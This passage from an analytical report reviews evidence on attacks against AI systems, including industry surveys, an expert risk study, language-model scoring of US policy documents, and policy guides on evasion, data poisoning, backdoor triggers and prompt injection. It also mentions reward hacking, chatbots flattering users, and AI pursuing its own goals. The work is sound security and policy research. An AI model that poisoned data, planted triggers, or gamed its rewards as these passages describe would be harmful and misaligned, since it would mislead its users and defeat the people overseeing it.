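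The number of recorded cases is weak evidence of how often attacks occur. Ten published incidents could mean 20 attacks if half of all attacks are published, or 10,000 if one in a thousand is. To estimate a rate, a researcher would also need to know how many systems were in use and for how long. No public record contains these figures for prompt injection or data poisoning.

The cases that become public are not a random sample either. Security researchers publish their discoveries because it brings them credit and customers, so demonstrations are common in the records. Companies usually prefer to disclose a flaw after they have fixed it. Victims may stay quiet to protect their reputations, and criminals have good reason to keep a working method secret. Some cases became public because they were impossible to hide, as when GPT-4o flattered many users at once.

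Detection is uneven too. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents after the victim, Hugging Face, had announced it, and a company with weaker security might never have noticed the intrusion. A poisoned model could be even harder to recognise, since its harmful answers may look like ordinary mistakes.

The records can understate or exaggerate the number of attacks. The DeepSeek claim, for example, now appears in a blog post and two policy papers, which could be mistaken for three pieces of evidence when there is only one, and it is weak. Few criminal attacks have been confirmed, perhaps because criminals find older methods easier or because nobody has detected the new ones. The cases above fit both explanations.

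Audits have the advantage that researchers know how many questions they asked, but they still can't tell how often real users get false answers without knowing what those users ask. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would provide that information without exposing anyone's conversations.

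## Surveys of the organisations that use AI and of experts

An organisation that would not publicise an attack may still admit to it in an anonymous survey, so surveys can reveal cases missing from public records. But respondents can report only the attacks they noticed and recognised as attacks on a model.

### What organisations feared in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed people at 28 organisations that already used machine learning for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each organisation, they spoke to a model developer and to someone responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most.

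| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model | 4 |
| Using a model with a backdoor | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

No organisation chose any of the other five attacks, which included adversarial examples in the physical world. Each organisation could pick only one attack, yet the published counts add up to 29, so at least one count must be wrong. The error is too small to change the main result that far more organisations feared poisoning than adversarial examples.

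Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning worried people because Tay, Microsoft's abusive chatbot, was well known. One financial company mentioned it. If so, the fear may have reflected publicity more than actual exposure. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that physical attacks ranked low because none of the organisations had products such as cars or drones.

Few organisations were prepared for any of these attacks. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more concerned about targeted phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against manipulation, but these toolkits do not.

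Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government, so the rest of the economy was probably no better prepared. The interviews covered only failures caused by an attacker and deliberately left out reward hacking, so they provide no evidence about how practitioners saw proxy objectives.

### What practitioners had encountered

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, received answers to an anonymous questionnaire from 139 people who worked with machine learning. They asked whether anyone had circumvented the respondent's AI systems, and 24 people (17.3%) said yes. The respondents' own descriptions make this figure look much less alarming:

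| What the respondent described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| An ordinary attack, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

Even among the five reports of evasion and poisoning, some were not clearly attacks. Two of the three evasion cases involved autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third, job applicants spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. One of the two poisoning reports gave few details. In the other, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

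That leaves three probable attacks on models among 139 respondents, or about 2%. If all nine unclear reports were also attacks on models, the share would be about 9%. The question covered any past incident, so neither figure is an annual rate.

About half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, while 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. Before naming any attacks, Grosse and colleagues had asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their work. They mentioned ordinary security problems, such as access control, 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. Poisoning came up seven times and evasion three times. Poisoning also ranked above evasion in the Microsoft interviews.

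Low awareness could hide some attacks, because an engineer who has never heard of poisoning may mistake a sudden loss of accuracy for a bug. Only 28.7% of respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and those who did tended to rate the attacks as more relevant. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews in which Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners had little awareness of such threats because they prioritised making their systems work.

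People can also mistake an accident for an attack. One respondent described a model that got worse because a single family of malware was too common in its training data. A badly configured filter had caused the imbalance, but it looked like poisoning.

To check whether respondents were calling everything a threat, Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it as significantly less relevant than the real attacks, so the ratings contain some information. But some still reported high concern about it, which suggests that others may have been guessing about the real attacks too.

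The sample was partly self-selected. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit used to test and defend models against attacks. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had not come across the subject or did not find it relevant to their work. Their absence probably made respondents look more knowledgeable, and perhaps more often attacked, than practitioners in general. Another person declined for confidentiality reasons. Such refusals could have the opposite effect if people with something to hide stay away.

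### Whether researchers study the wrong attackers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argued that academics study attackers unlike those that companies face. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team could not identify anyone who had carried out a real attack by computing gradients, the slopes used in white-box attacks.

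Researchers usually test evasion attacks with a limit on how much the attacker may change an input. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) noted that it was unclear how this approach applied to deployed systems, where attackers also have other methods. A spammer, for example, can rewrite a whole message to get it past a filter instead of looking for the smallest change that works.

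*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out, for example, that a real attacker can't see the gradients of a model that detects network intruders, and that the model's owner doesn't let outsiders query it. The attacker also can't change each measurement of the traffic separately, since sending more packets usually increases the amount of data sent. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

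The practitioners' answers partly support this argument. When Grosse and colleagues' respondents explained why they considered poisoning or evasion irrelevant, they most often said that outsiders could not reach the necessary data (14 times for poisoning and 11 for evasion). *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) likewise suggests that practitioners may worry little because their models do have a small attack surface. The attacks that respondents described were also crude, such as sabotaging labels or spamming a recruitment system, neither of which requires gradients.

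However, even a company that finds the input that fooled its model usually can't tell whether the attacker computed gradients to produce it. The surveys are therefore good evidence that crude attacks happen, but only weak evidence that sophisticated attacks don't.

Reviews of known cases have a similar limitation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Academics carried out some of them with no malicious purpose, and others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. This weakens the evidence that criminals use such methods, but any attacks they have kept secret would be missing from a list of published cases.

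Attackers can use much the same strategy without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which studies a malware detector in commercial use, suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents had seen users do something like this by hand, posting different comments to learn what set off the company's spam and abuse filters and then sharing what they had learned. The respondent mentioned this when asked about a different attack, finding out whether a record was in the training data, so a simple count of answers would have miscategorised it.

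Apruzzese and colleagues therefore seem to be right about how most attackers work, but weaknesses found using gradients still matter, because a patient attacker may find some of the same failures by trial and error.

Language models have since weakened the argument that outsiders have too little access. Any stranger can send text to an email assistant, and human participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition broke its defences without using gradients. Help Net Security reports a 2025 survey by NASCIO, an association of US state chief information officers, in which 82% of 51 state and territorial officers said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. These figures don't measure attacks, but many more public employees now work with the kind of system that prompt injection targets.

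### What experts expect by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. The study, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings. In October and November they saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

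Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings. The group can still agree on a wrong answer.

For each risk in their own area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once for a future in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and again for one in which they take practical, cost-effective measures. Three of the 24 risks come closest to the weaknesses in trained models:

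| Risk | What its definition covers | Experts who claimed expertise | Average chance of catastrophe with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System security | Exploitable flaws in AI systems, development tools and hardware | 103 | 5% to 10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Unreliable performance under varying conditions | 127 | 5% to 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Conflict with human goals or values, including through reward hacking | 125 | 9% |

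The average was at least 5% for all 24 risks in the study and exceeded 10% for only five. Security and robustness were not among those five, so their averages were between 5% and 10%. For AI pursuing its own goals, practical measures lowered the average by 8 percentage points, from about 17%.

None of the three risks was among the five that the experts considered most severe without new measures. Those five did include the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, with an estimated 21% chance of catastrophe. That category covers people who use AI to attack others. Attacks on AI itself, such as prompt injection, belong to the system security category, so the 21% does not measure how dangerous they are.

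These averages can hide large disagreements. An average of 17% could mean that most experts gave a figure near 17%, or that four-fifths said 5% and the rest said 65%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as AI pursuing its own goals.

The figures may also be too high. Some experts had volunteered through a public form, and only 163 of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part, and each expert rated only subjects they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance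 of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, although one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people.

The results are more useful for comparing risks than as probabilities. However, different groups of experts rated security and robustness, so a difference between the two ratings could reflect differences between the groups. The experts were also not asked which measures would work, so the lower figures in the second scenario are not evidence that any particular defence is effective.

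Experts also understood the same risk in different ways. Of two who commented on system security, one said that the vulnerability is in the surrounding system, not the model, and that the company deploying it should be responsible. The other blamed the way language models process all prompts alike, whoever wrote them, and concluded that only external safeguards could help. A third expert objected to describing users as highly vulnerable, arguing that although users may suffer the harm, developers and deployers are the ones exposed to attack.

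The same problem affects the rating for AI pursuing its own goals. Some experts considered this risk implausible because they thought current systems had no goals of their own. But the definition covers reward hacking, such as a boat-racing program circling to collect points, as well as an AI system seizing power. Experts would give very different ratings depending on which of these they pictured.

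Asking people to describe specific events reduces this confusion. Grosse and colleagues asked what had happened, so they could separate evasion and poisoning from stolen computing power. If they had asked only a yes-or-no question, all 24 reports would have counted as attacks on AI.

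## Counts of what policy documents cover

Researchers measure how much governments have written about a risk by collecting policy documents and counting how many mention it. The result depends on which documents they collect and what they treat as a mention.

### Where policy texts get their evidence

Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, in *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, reviewed the field for the UK government. The team, at Queen's University Belfast, started with about 18,000 English-language publications from 2013 to December 2023 and analysed 415 of them:

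| Kind of document | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 323 | 77.8% |
| Documents from standards organisations | 41 | 9.9% |
| Industry reports and white papers | 31 | 7.5% |
| Documents from governments and international bodies | 20 | 4.8% |

Governments may have written more than the table shows. The team searched two academic databases with 30 terms, many of which name a particular attack or defence, such as "backdoor attacks". For everything else, it ran three Google searches built around the phrase "AI security". Those searches could easily miss a ministry's paper that discusses poisoning under a heading such as "trustworthy AI".

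Most of the academic papers in the review reported experiments. The government and standards documents relied on non-empirical analysis, the review's term for drawing on published literature, current events and expert opinion without measuring anything new. A ministry can cite an experiment without repeating it, but its advice then depends on the quality of that experiment.

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues think many of those experiments were unrealistic. About 60% of the papers presented white-box attacks, and 25% assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. Both scenarios can be realistic, since some models are open and outsiders can sometimes alter training data.

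The team also found no evaluation "in the wild", though a handful of studies used realistic testbeds or simulators. This finding applies only to the sample, which came entirely from leading journals and conferences. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* had reported success against a commercial system in 2019, and the review itself cites an attack that extracted training data from the live version of ChatGPT. Still, if most defences had been tested only in laboratories, there was little evidence that those recommended in the guidance would work in a real product.

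Almost none of the academic papers contained specific recommendations, so companies, governments and standards organisations wrote most of the guidance. Most of the standards covered the design of AI systems, and only a few covered development, deployment or monitoring. This is a serious gap for prompt injection, which happens after deployment.

### Scoring documents from no coverage to good coverage

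The Belfast team counted documents about AI security but did not measure how extensively each one covered a given risk. A larger project has tried to measure this for documents in the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. The archive belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

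Researchers from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues AI risks, used a language model to score each policy document on the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate. CSET reports that the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents in a pilot. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the project covered more than 1,000 documents by April 2026.

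For each risk, the model gives a document one of three scores:

- **No coverage (1):** the document does not mention the risk.
- **Minimal coverage (2):** the document mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, and describes no specific measures against it.
- **Good coverage (3):** the document describes comprehensive measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph.

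A bill that directed government agencies to "consider the security of AI systems", with no further detail, would score 2 for system security. A rule that made agencies record the source of all training data, test each model against hidden instructions and report any failure within 30 days would score 3.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's count, more documents cover system security than any other risk. Governance failure comes next, followed by lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The welfare of AI systems and the risks of many AI agents interacting rank near the bottom.

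### Breadth and depth in US federal documents

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used these scores to study 684 federal documents. Each had its last major activity, such as its proposal or enactment, between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each risk, the researchers calculated

breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ all 684 documents,

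depth = documents with good coverage ÷ documents that mention the risk.

For system security, the model rated coverage as absent in 352 documents, minimal in 259 and good in 73. So 332 of the 684 documents mention the risk, a breadth of 48.5%. Of those 332, 73 have good coverage, a depth of 22.0%. Multiplying breadth by depth gives the share of all documents that have good coverage, 10.7%.

The rows closest to the weaknesses in trained models are these:

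| Risk | Minimal coverage | Good coverage | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System security vulnerabilities and attacks | 259 | 73 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 190 | 71 | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 52 | 32 | 12.3% | 38.1% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 28 | 10 | 5.6% | 26.3% |

Unequal performance belongs in the table because its definition includes the effects of biased training data, and AI pursuing its own goals belongs there because its definition includes reward hacking.

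More documents mention system security than any other risk, but it ranks only 17th of 23 for depth, which is the share of documents mentioning a risk that cover it well. The ranking leaves out AI welfare, which no document mentions. Even the highest depth, for exposure to toxic content, is only 44.7%.

A low depth can be misleading because depth falls whenever more documents mention a risk in passing. If Congress published another 100 bills with one sentence each on AI security, the depth for system security would drop from 22.0% to 16.9% (73 ÷ 432), even though no measures had been removed. System security has the second-highest number of documents with good coverage, 73, behind governance failure with 107.

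The brevity could also be deliberate. Hung and colleagues note that flexible wording lets a rule apply to circumstances its writers did not foresee. They also raise the possibility of symbolic governance, in which a document mentions a risk but imposes no enforceable duties. For example, some documents require an agency to draw up a roadmap for dealing with AI security vulnerabilities but include no criteria for judging the result. The effect of such an order depends on what the agency does next, which a score for the document cannot measure.

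### How wrong the scores could be

All these figures depend on a language model's judgement, which human reviewers checked on only six documents, giving six comparisons for any single risk. A model that misjudged a risk in 39% of documents would still agree with the reviewers on all six about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that spot checks are helping it correct mistakes and that a systematic validation is still under way.

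One known error is that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when it only contains language about governance. Governance failure came first in the pilot's ranking, but an earlier version of the results, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model handled this risk too poorly for its ranking to be reliable. The scoring rules that Hung and colleagues print now count a description of a governance structure only if the document also explains how the structure might fail. The model may make a similar error with system security, since many of the documents concern defence and often use the word "security".

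If the model over-credits a document by recording a mention that isn't there, the reported breadth is too high and the reported depth too low. If it instead rates a brief mention as good coverage, the reported depth is too high. Nobody has published how often each error occurs, so the true depth could be higher or lower than the reported figure.

The first mistake, though, would overturn the main finding only if the model had invented most of its brief mentions. System security has 73 documents with good coverage, so for its depth to reach 50%, only 146 documents could truly mention the risk. That would mean 186 of the model's 259 brief mentions (72%) were false. The equivalent figures are 119 of 190 (63%) for robustness and 18 of 28 (64%) for AI pursuing its own goals. Errors on that scale are unlikely, so the finding that most mentions are thin is fairly safe for these three risks.

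This result is much less certain for risks near 50%. Toxic content would reach 50% if only four of its 21 brief mentions were mistakes. Differences in depth between the three risks are also weak evidence. If five of the ten documents with good coverage of AI pursuing its own goals should have scored only 2, the depth for that risk would halve, to 13.2%. Five such errors would lower the depth for system security by only 1.5 percentage points.

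Tags assigned by people provide a partial check on the model's scores. The archive's staff read each document and tag its themes, and a second person reviews the tags. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* used these tags to analyse 147 laws and parts of laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Security was the most common risk-related theme, followed by reliability. The high rank of security and robustness in the model's scores is therefore probably not just a model error.

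The human tags have their own problem because "security" covers a lot. Of the laws given as examples of governing security, one orders the Department of Defense to evaluate cybersecurity products for mobile devices, and another sets up a centre at the National Security Agency to develop guidance against techniques for defeating AI. Both count as documents on security, but only the second is clearly about attacks on AI systems.

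### What the archive includes

Each document counts once, so the results also depend on what the archive treats as a document. The annual defence authorisation act is a huge law with a few scattered provisions on AI. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that the archive's staff divide such laws into one document for each distinct provision. A defence act that mentions AI security in ten provisions could therefore count ten times, while an executive order that covers the whole government counts once. Dividing laws this way raises the number of documents on national security, and most of the 147 enacted texts came from defence acts.

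The archive also contains bills that never became law, because it aims to include all federal legislation on AI proposed or enacted since 2020. Hung and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of attention. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the blogger learnbydoingwithsteven summarises the April 2026 results for the whole archive and reports that, of the texts the model classified as binding law, 44% were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals. If this second-hand account is right, more than half of these texts are not currently binding.

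Most of the 147 enacted laws commissioned studies, funded research, brought people together or called for further guidance. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems, so a law can discuss AI security at length without requiring developers to do anything about it.

The archive leaves out most laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, so its counts can understate how much AI is regulated. For example, experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave the finance and insurance sector a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents in any group of risks mention the sector. Banks must already follow many general rules, some of which may cover the AI they use, so a shortage of documents about AI in finance does not mean that nobody regulates it. Hung and colleagues make this point themselves and present the gaps as places to investigate.

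The skew towards the United States also limits the results. The archive's staff collect documents from American states and from other countries as opportunities arise and do not claim that these are representative. The 684-document study excludes them, so it supports no conclusions about policy in Europe, China or the world as a whole.

### Measures without explanations

A document can reach good coverage without explaining anything, because the score depends on whether it describes measures such as tests, records or duties to report. For example, a rule that requires every agency to keep a register of its training data, but never gives a reason, could score 3 for system security. A parliamentary briefing that spends five pages explaining how a few hundred planted web pages can create a backdoor, but proposes nothing, could not meet the definition of good coverage. It is unclear from the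 scoring rules what score the briefing would get.

The average depth of 22.0% for system security therefore doesn't measure how many documents explain poisoning or prompt injection. The true number could be lower if most of the 73 documents with good coverage list duties without giving reasons, or higher if some of the 259 with minimal coverage contain a clear sentence or two on how an attack works. Counting these explanations would require separate scores for naming a weakness, explaining how it works and setting out measures against it.

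The risk categories also do not match the ways trained models fail. System security includes ordinary hacking, so a stolen password and a poisoned dataset go into the same category. Accidental bias in training data goes under unequal performance, although an attacker may be able to exploit the same bias. Brittleness goes under lack of robustness when a model fails in unfamiliar conditions, but under system security when somebody causes the failure on purpose. No row shows how many documents deal with training data as such.

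MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* found that documents across the archive mention risks most often in connection with deploying, operating and monitoring a system, and less often in connection with collecting and processing data. Policymakers may therefore be paying little attention to the stage at which poisoning happens. However, system security was among the few risks that came up at all six stages. Even so, a document that discusses security during data collection might cover only the theft of data, not poisoning.

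Proxy objectives are the hardest of the three weaknesses to find in these counts. Reward hacking falls under AI pursuing its own goals, a category that also covers AI that deceives people or seeks power. All ten documents with good coverage of that category could be about deception or power-seeking and contain nothing about a flawed reward. A document about chatbots that flatter their users might be scored under false information or overreliance instead, because it describes the effect and not the training that caused it.

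The counts also cannot show whether policymakers treat proxy objectives as a security matter. The Belfast review covered only risks that involve a malicious attacker and left out safety and reliability, so it could not have found this. The 684-document study reports the number of documents for each risk separately, so it does not show how many of the 38 documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals also mention system security. If the two topics were unrelated, about 18 would mention both by chance. Even a document that mentions both may discuss them in different chapters without connecting them.

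To settle the question, someone would have to look for documents that state that an outsider can exploit a flawed proxy, for instance by sending dishonest ratings to a chatbot that learns from its users. The 38 documents would be a reasonable place to start, and one person could read them all in full.

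## Close reading of policy reports: which explain the weaknesses and which list them

A government document can earn the top score for security coverage without explaining how poisoning works, because the scores reward measures. To find out whether a text explains a weakness, somebody has to read it with fixed questions in mind. The test below is not an established standard. It is new, made for this comparison, and other readers could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. A text analyses a weakness if it gives all of the following:

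1. the mechanism, or how the failure comes about;
2. the attacker's access, or who could cause the failure and what they would have to reach;
3. evidence, from experiments or real cases;
4. the consequence for a named use, such as a car or a hospital;
5. a countermeasure and its limits.

A text that only names the weakness lists it, and many texts fall somewhere in between.

An analysis can take fewer than 60 words, as this one does: "Anyone who can comment on a website may plant text that a developer later trains on. In experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to make models write gibberish after a trigger word. An email assistant with this flaw would fail on any message containing the word. Filters stop most planted comments, but the attacker can post more."

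The test doesn't check whether a text is right, so a document can pass with weak evidence. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, support their warning about poisoning partly with the unproven claim about DeepSeek R1. A document about accidents can't pass, because it doesn't describe an attacker. That isn't a fault in a safety document, but someone who relies on it for security needs to know that it leaves attackers out.

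### Which texts pass

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) is a guide of about 80 pages for policymakers, published by Harvard's Belfer Center. Lohn's *Hacking AI* is a shorter primer on many of the same attacks. His *Poison in the Well* (2021), published six months later, examines the datasets, trained models and code that developers share. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains proxy objectives to a policy audience. The workshop report by Musser and colleagues is about how far ordinary security practice can cope with flaws in AI.

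| Text and weakness | Mechanism | Attacker's access | Evidence | Named use | Countermeasure and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comiter on evasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comiter on poisoning | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Lohn, *Hacking AI*, on evasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lohn, *Hacking AI*, on poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Lohn, *Poison in the Well*, on poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
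| Rudner and Toner on proxy objectives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Musser and colleagues, survey of known attacks, on poisoning | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Comiter's guide and *Hacking AI* contain nothing on proxy objectives, so they have no row for them.

Comiter is rated only "partly" for evidence on poisoning because the guide's demonstrations mostly concern federated learning, in which users' devices each train a small model and the developer combines them. Someone who controls one device can corrupt its contribution. For the more common case of a corrupted dataset, Comiter relies on an invented example in which an attacker replaces some photographs of Alice with photographs of Bob, and a security door then lets Bob in as Alice.

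In *Hacking AI*, Lohn offers one remedy for poisoning, which is to freeze the model so that it learns nothing new, but a frozen model cannot adapt to new evasion attacks. *Poison in the Well* recommends a trusted repository of the most important shared models and datasets. Whoever ran it would need a way to check what went in, yet Lohn warns that poison in a trained model is "easy to hide and hard to spot". Several other recommendations, such as competitions to detect poison, are ways of looking for a remedy.

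*Poison in the Well* draws on two kinds of evidence. The first is that criminals and spies have corrupted shared software many times. In 2018, someone stole the password of the developer of SSH Decorator, a library that helps secure connections between computers, and changed the code to send out users' secret keys. The second is that researchers have corrupted shared models. One team's model judged reviews normally unless a review contained an unusual letter combination such as "cf" or "bb", and the trigger still worked after the model was retrained on new data. Lohn expects criminals and spies to start poisoning models too, and writes that poison in shared resources "seems inevitable". That prediction is reasonable, but neither kind of evidence includes a case of a criminal poisoning a model.

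### A model that recognises enemy aircraft

Comiter's guide is the clearest example of a report that explains the weaknesses, mainly because it works through what attackers can do with different levels of access. An attacker who has the model can compute an adversarial example with published software. One who has only the training data can train a copy and attack that, and one who has neither can gather similar data or study a public service's answers. Someone with no information can keep uploading altered pictures to a content filter until one gets through.

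One example combines most of the test's five parts. Suppose an air force trains a model to recognise an enemy's aircraft from their radar signatures. It encrypts the data, stores it perfectly and detects every intruder. The enemy can still record the radar signatures of its own aircraft, train a similar model and work out how to fool the original. It can also alter those aircraft while the air force is collecting data, so that the data is misleading before anyone stores it. Comiter concludes that AI may not suit this task. The example shows why encryption is useful and why it may fail, which a warning about "adversarial attacks on military AI" would not.

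Comiter also admits that an attack in preparation is hard to notice. A user who sends the same picture to a content filter a hundred times may be an attacker looking for a way past it or a developer testing new software. Throughout the guide, Comiter presents countermeasures as ways to make attacks harder and less damaging, since "there is currently no concept of an 'unattackable' AI system".

The guide is weaker on how dangerous the attacks are. It opens with a terrorist who uses $1.50 worth of tape to make self-driving cars misclassify stop signs as green lights, citing the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues. That experiment did not involve a self-driving car, and such attacks mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on real cars. Lohn cites the same experiment more cautiously, noting that the altered sign does harm only if nothing else makes the car stop before a busy junction.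 Both texts pass the test on evasion, but Lohn's account has held up better.

Comiter proposes that anyone planning an AI system ask what value it adds, how easily someone could attack it, what damage an attack would do, what would be lost by doing without the system and what the alternatives are. For a social network's filter for extremist posts, the answers favour using AI. People can't check billions of images a day, and an attack would at worst make the filter useless, which is no worse than having no filter.

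That last step is wrong, though, because a poisoned filter could learn that an opposition party's slogan is extremist and remove harmless posts, which is worse than having no filter. Such errors already happen by accident. *Hacking AI* mentions that a Twitter system for finding misleading posts about COVID-19 flagged one that began "Do not give oxygen to the idea", although the post was about strong AI. Comiter's own account of attackers' aims includes setting off so many false alarms that the operator switches a system off.

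The advice to keep training data secret also has a drawback, which Comiter acknowledges. Publishing data and models lets outsiders check them for bias, but "these exact actions double as a list of worst practices" for security. Comiter suggests that a trusted third party do the checking instead. This would preserve some scrutiny, though fewer people could find the accidental flaws. Comiter warns elsewhere in the guide that mislabelled or missing data can leave a system open to attack, even when the cause is human error or a failed sensor.

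### Half a sentence on poisoning

The clearest case of listing is in Musser and colleagues' survey of known attacks. Their entry for poisoning reads, "datasets have been poisoned in ways that pervert system outputs or render them unreliable". A note gives sources, and the rest of the sentence is about private data. A hospital manager would learn from this that poisoning exists, but not whether to worry about a supplier, a member of staff or a stranger with a website.

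Musser and colleagues explain in some detail why flaws in AI are generally hard to predict and repair, but they only list the individual kinds. They were brief because they wrote for people who manage security risks. They argue that the problems "may be as much social as they are technological", and most of their advice concerns how organisations share information, plan for failures and decide who is responsible.

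Musser and colleagues explain that removing a vulnerability may require retraining the model, but this general account leaves out differences that matter in practice. Retraining on adversarial examples can help against evasion, but if someone has poisoned the training data, retraining on the same data would put the backdoor back. A manager has to know which weakness the model has before deciding whether retraining is worth the money. Musser and colleagues do call for researchers and security practitioners to identify realistic threat models together, which would supply some of the missing detail.

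A longer list of examples isn't necessarily an analysis. A policy memo from INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for national security studies, gives several cases of data poisoning: the manipulation of Wikipedia and of the LAION image dataset, the Pravda network's propaganda, and corrupted medical data in a model for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. These cases have little in common beyond the word "poisoning". The research on Wikipedia and LAION showed that such an attack was feasible, while the Pravda network is a real campaign. A hospital can check its own dosing records, but it can't control what an AI company collects from Wikipedia.

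INSS then helps connect the cases by comparing an AI system to a three-storey building with data as the foundation, because both training and live searches depend on data. It notes that Pravda's articles could affect a chatbot through either one.

### Reporting flaws that nobody can patch

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the developer privately, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each published flaw an identifier, and a separate scoring system rates how serious it is. Security teams use both to decide what to repair first.

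*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (Dempsey and Grotto, 2021), a working paper from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, argues for applying these practices to AI. Its summary names evasion, data poisoning and the copying of models in a single sentence, alongside ordinary software flaws. The main problem it identifies is that too many organisations adopt AI without knowing that it has such weaknesses. Regular reports of flaws in real products would make the danger harder to overlook and help organisations decide how to respond. In the Microsoft interviews of 2020, few organisations were prepared for such attacks, which supports this diagnosis.

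The practice does not fit AI well, however. A researcher who stays silent until the maker has fixed a flaw is assuming that the maker can fix it. If no fix exists, the researcher can either stay silent, which leaves users unaware, or publish, which tells attackers what to do. Flaws in models are also hard to catalogue, because they may disappear when the company retrains the model or exist only in some customers' versions. Musser and colleagues recommend experimenting with existing security processes before designing new ones. This seems sensible, because these problems are worse for some flaws than for others.

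Comiter argues, more radically, that AI reverses the usual debate about disclosure. In ordinary software the flaw is secret and easy to fix once revealed, whereas in AI "the vulnerability is known but the remedy is unknown". The difficult decision would then be whether to publish a defence. Comiter's example is a Uighur Muslim in China who wears specially patterned glasses to avoid face recognition. Publishing a defence against such glasses would protect an American airport, but would also help the Chinese government identify the wearer.

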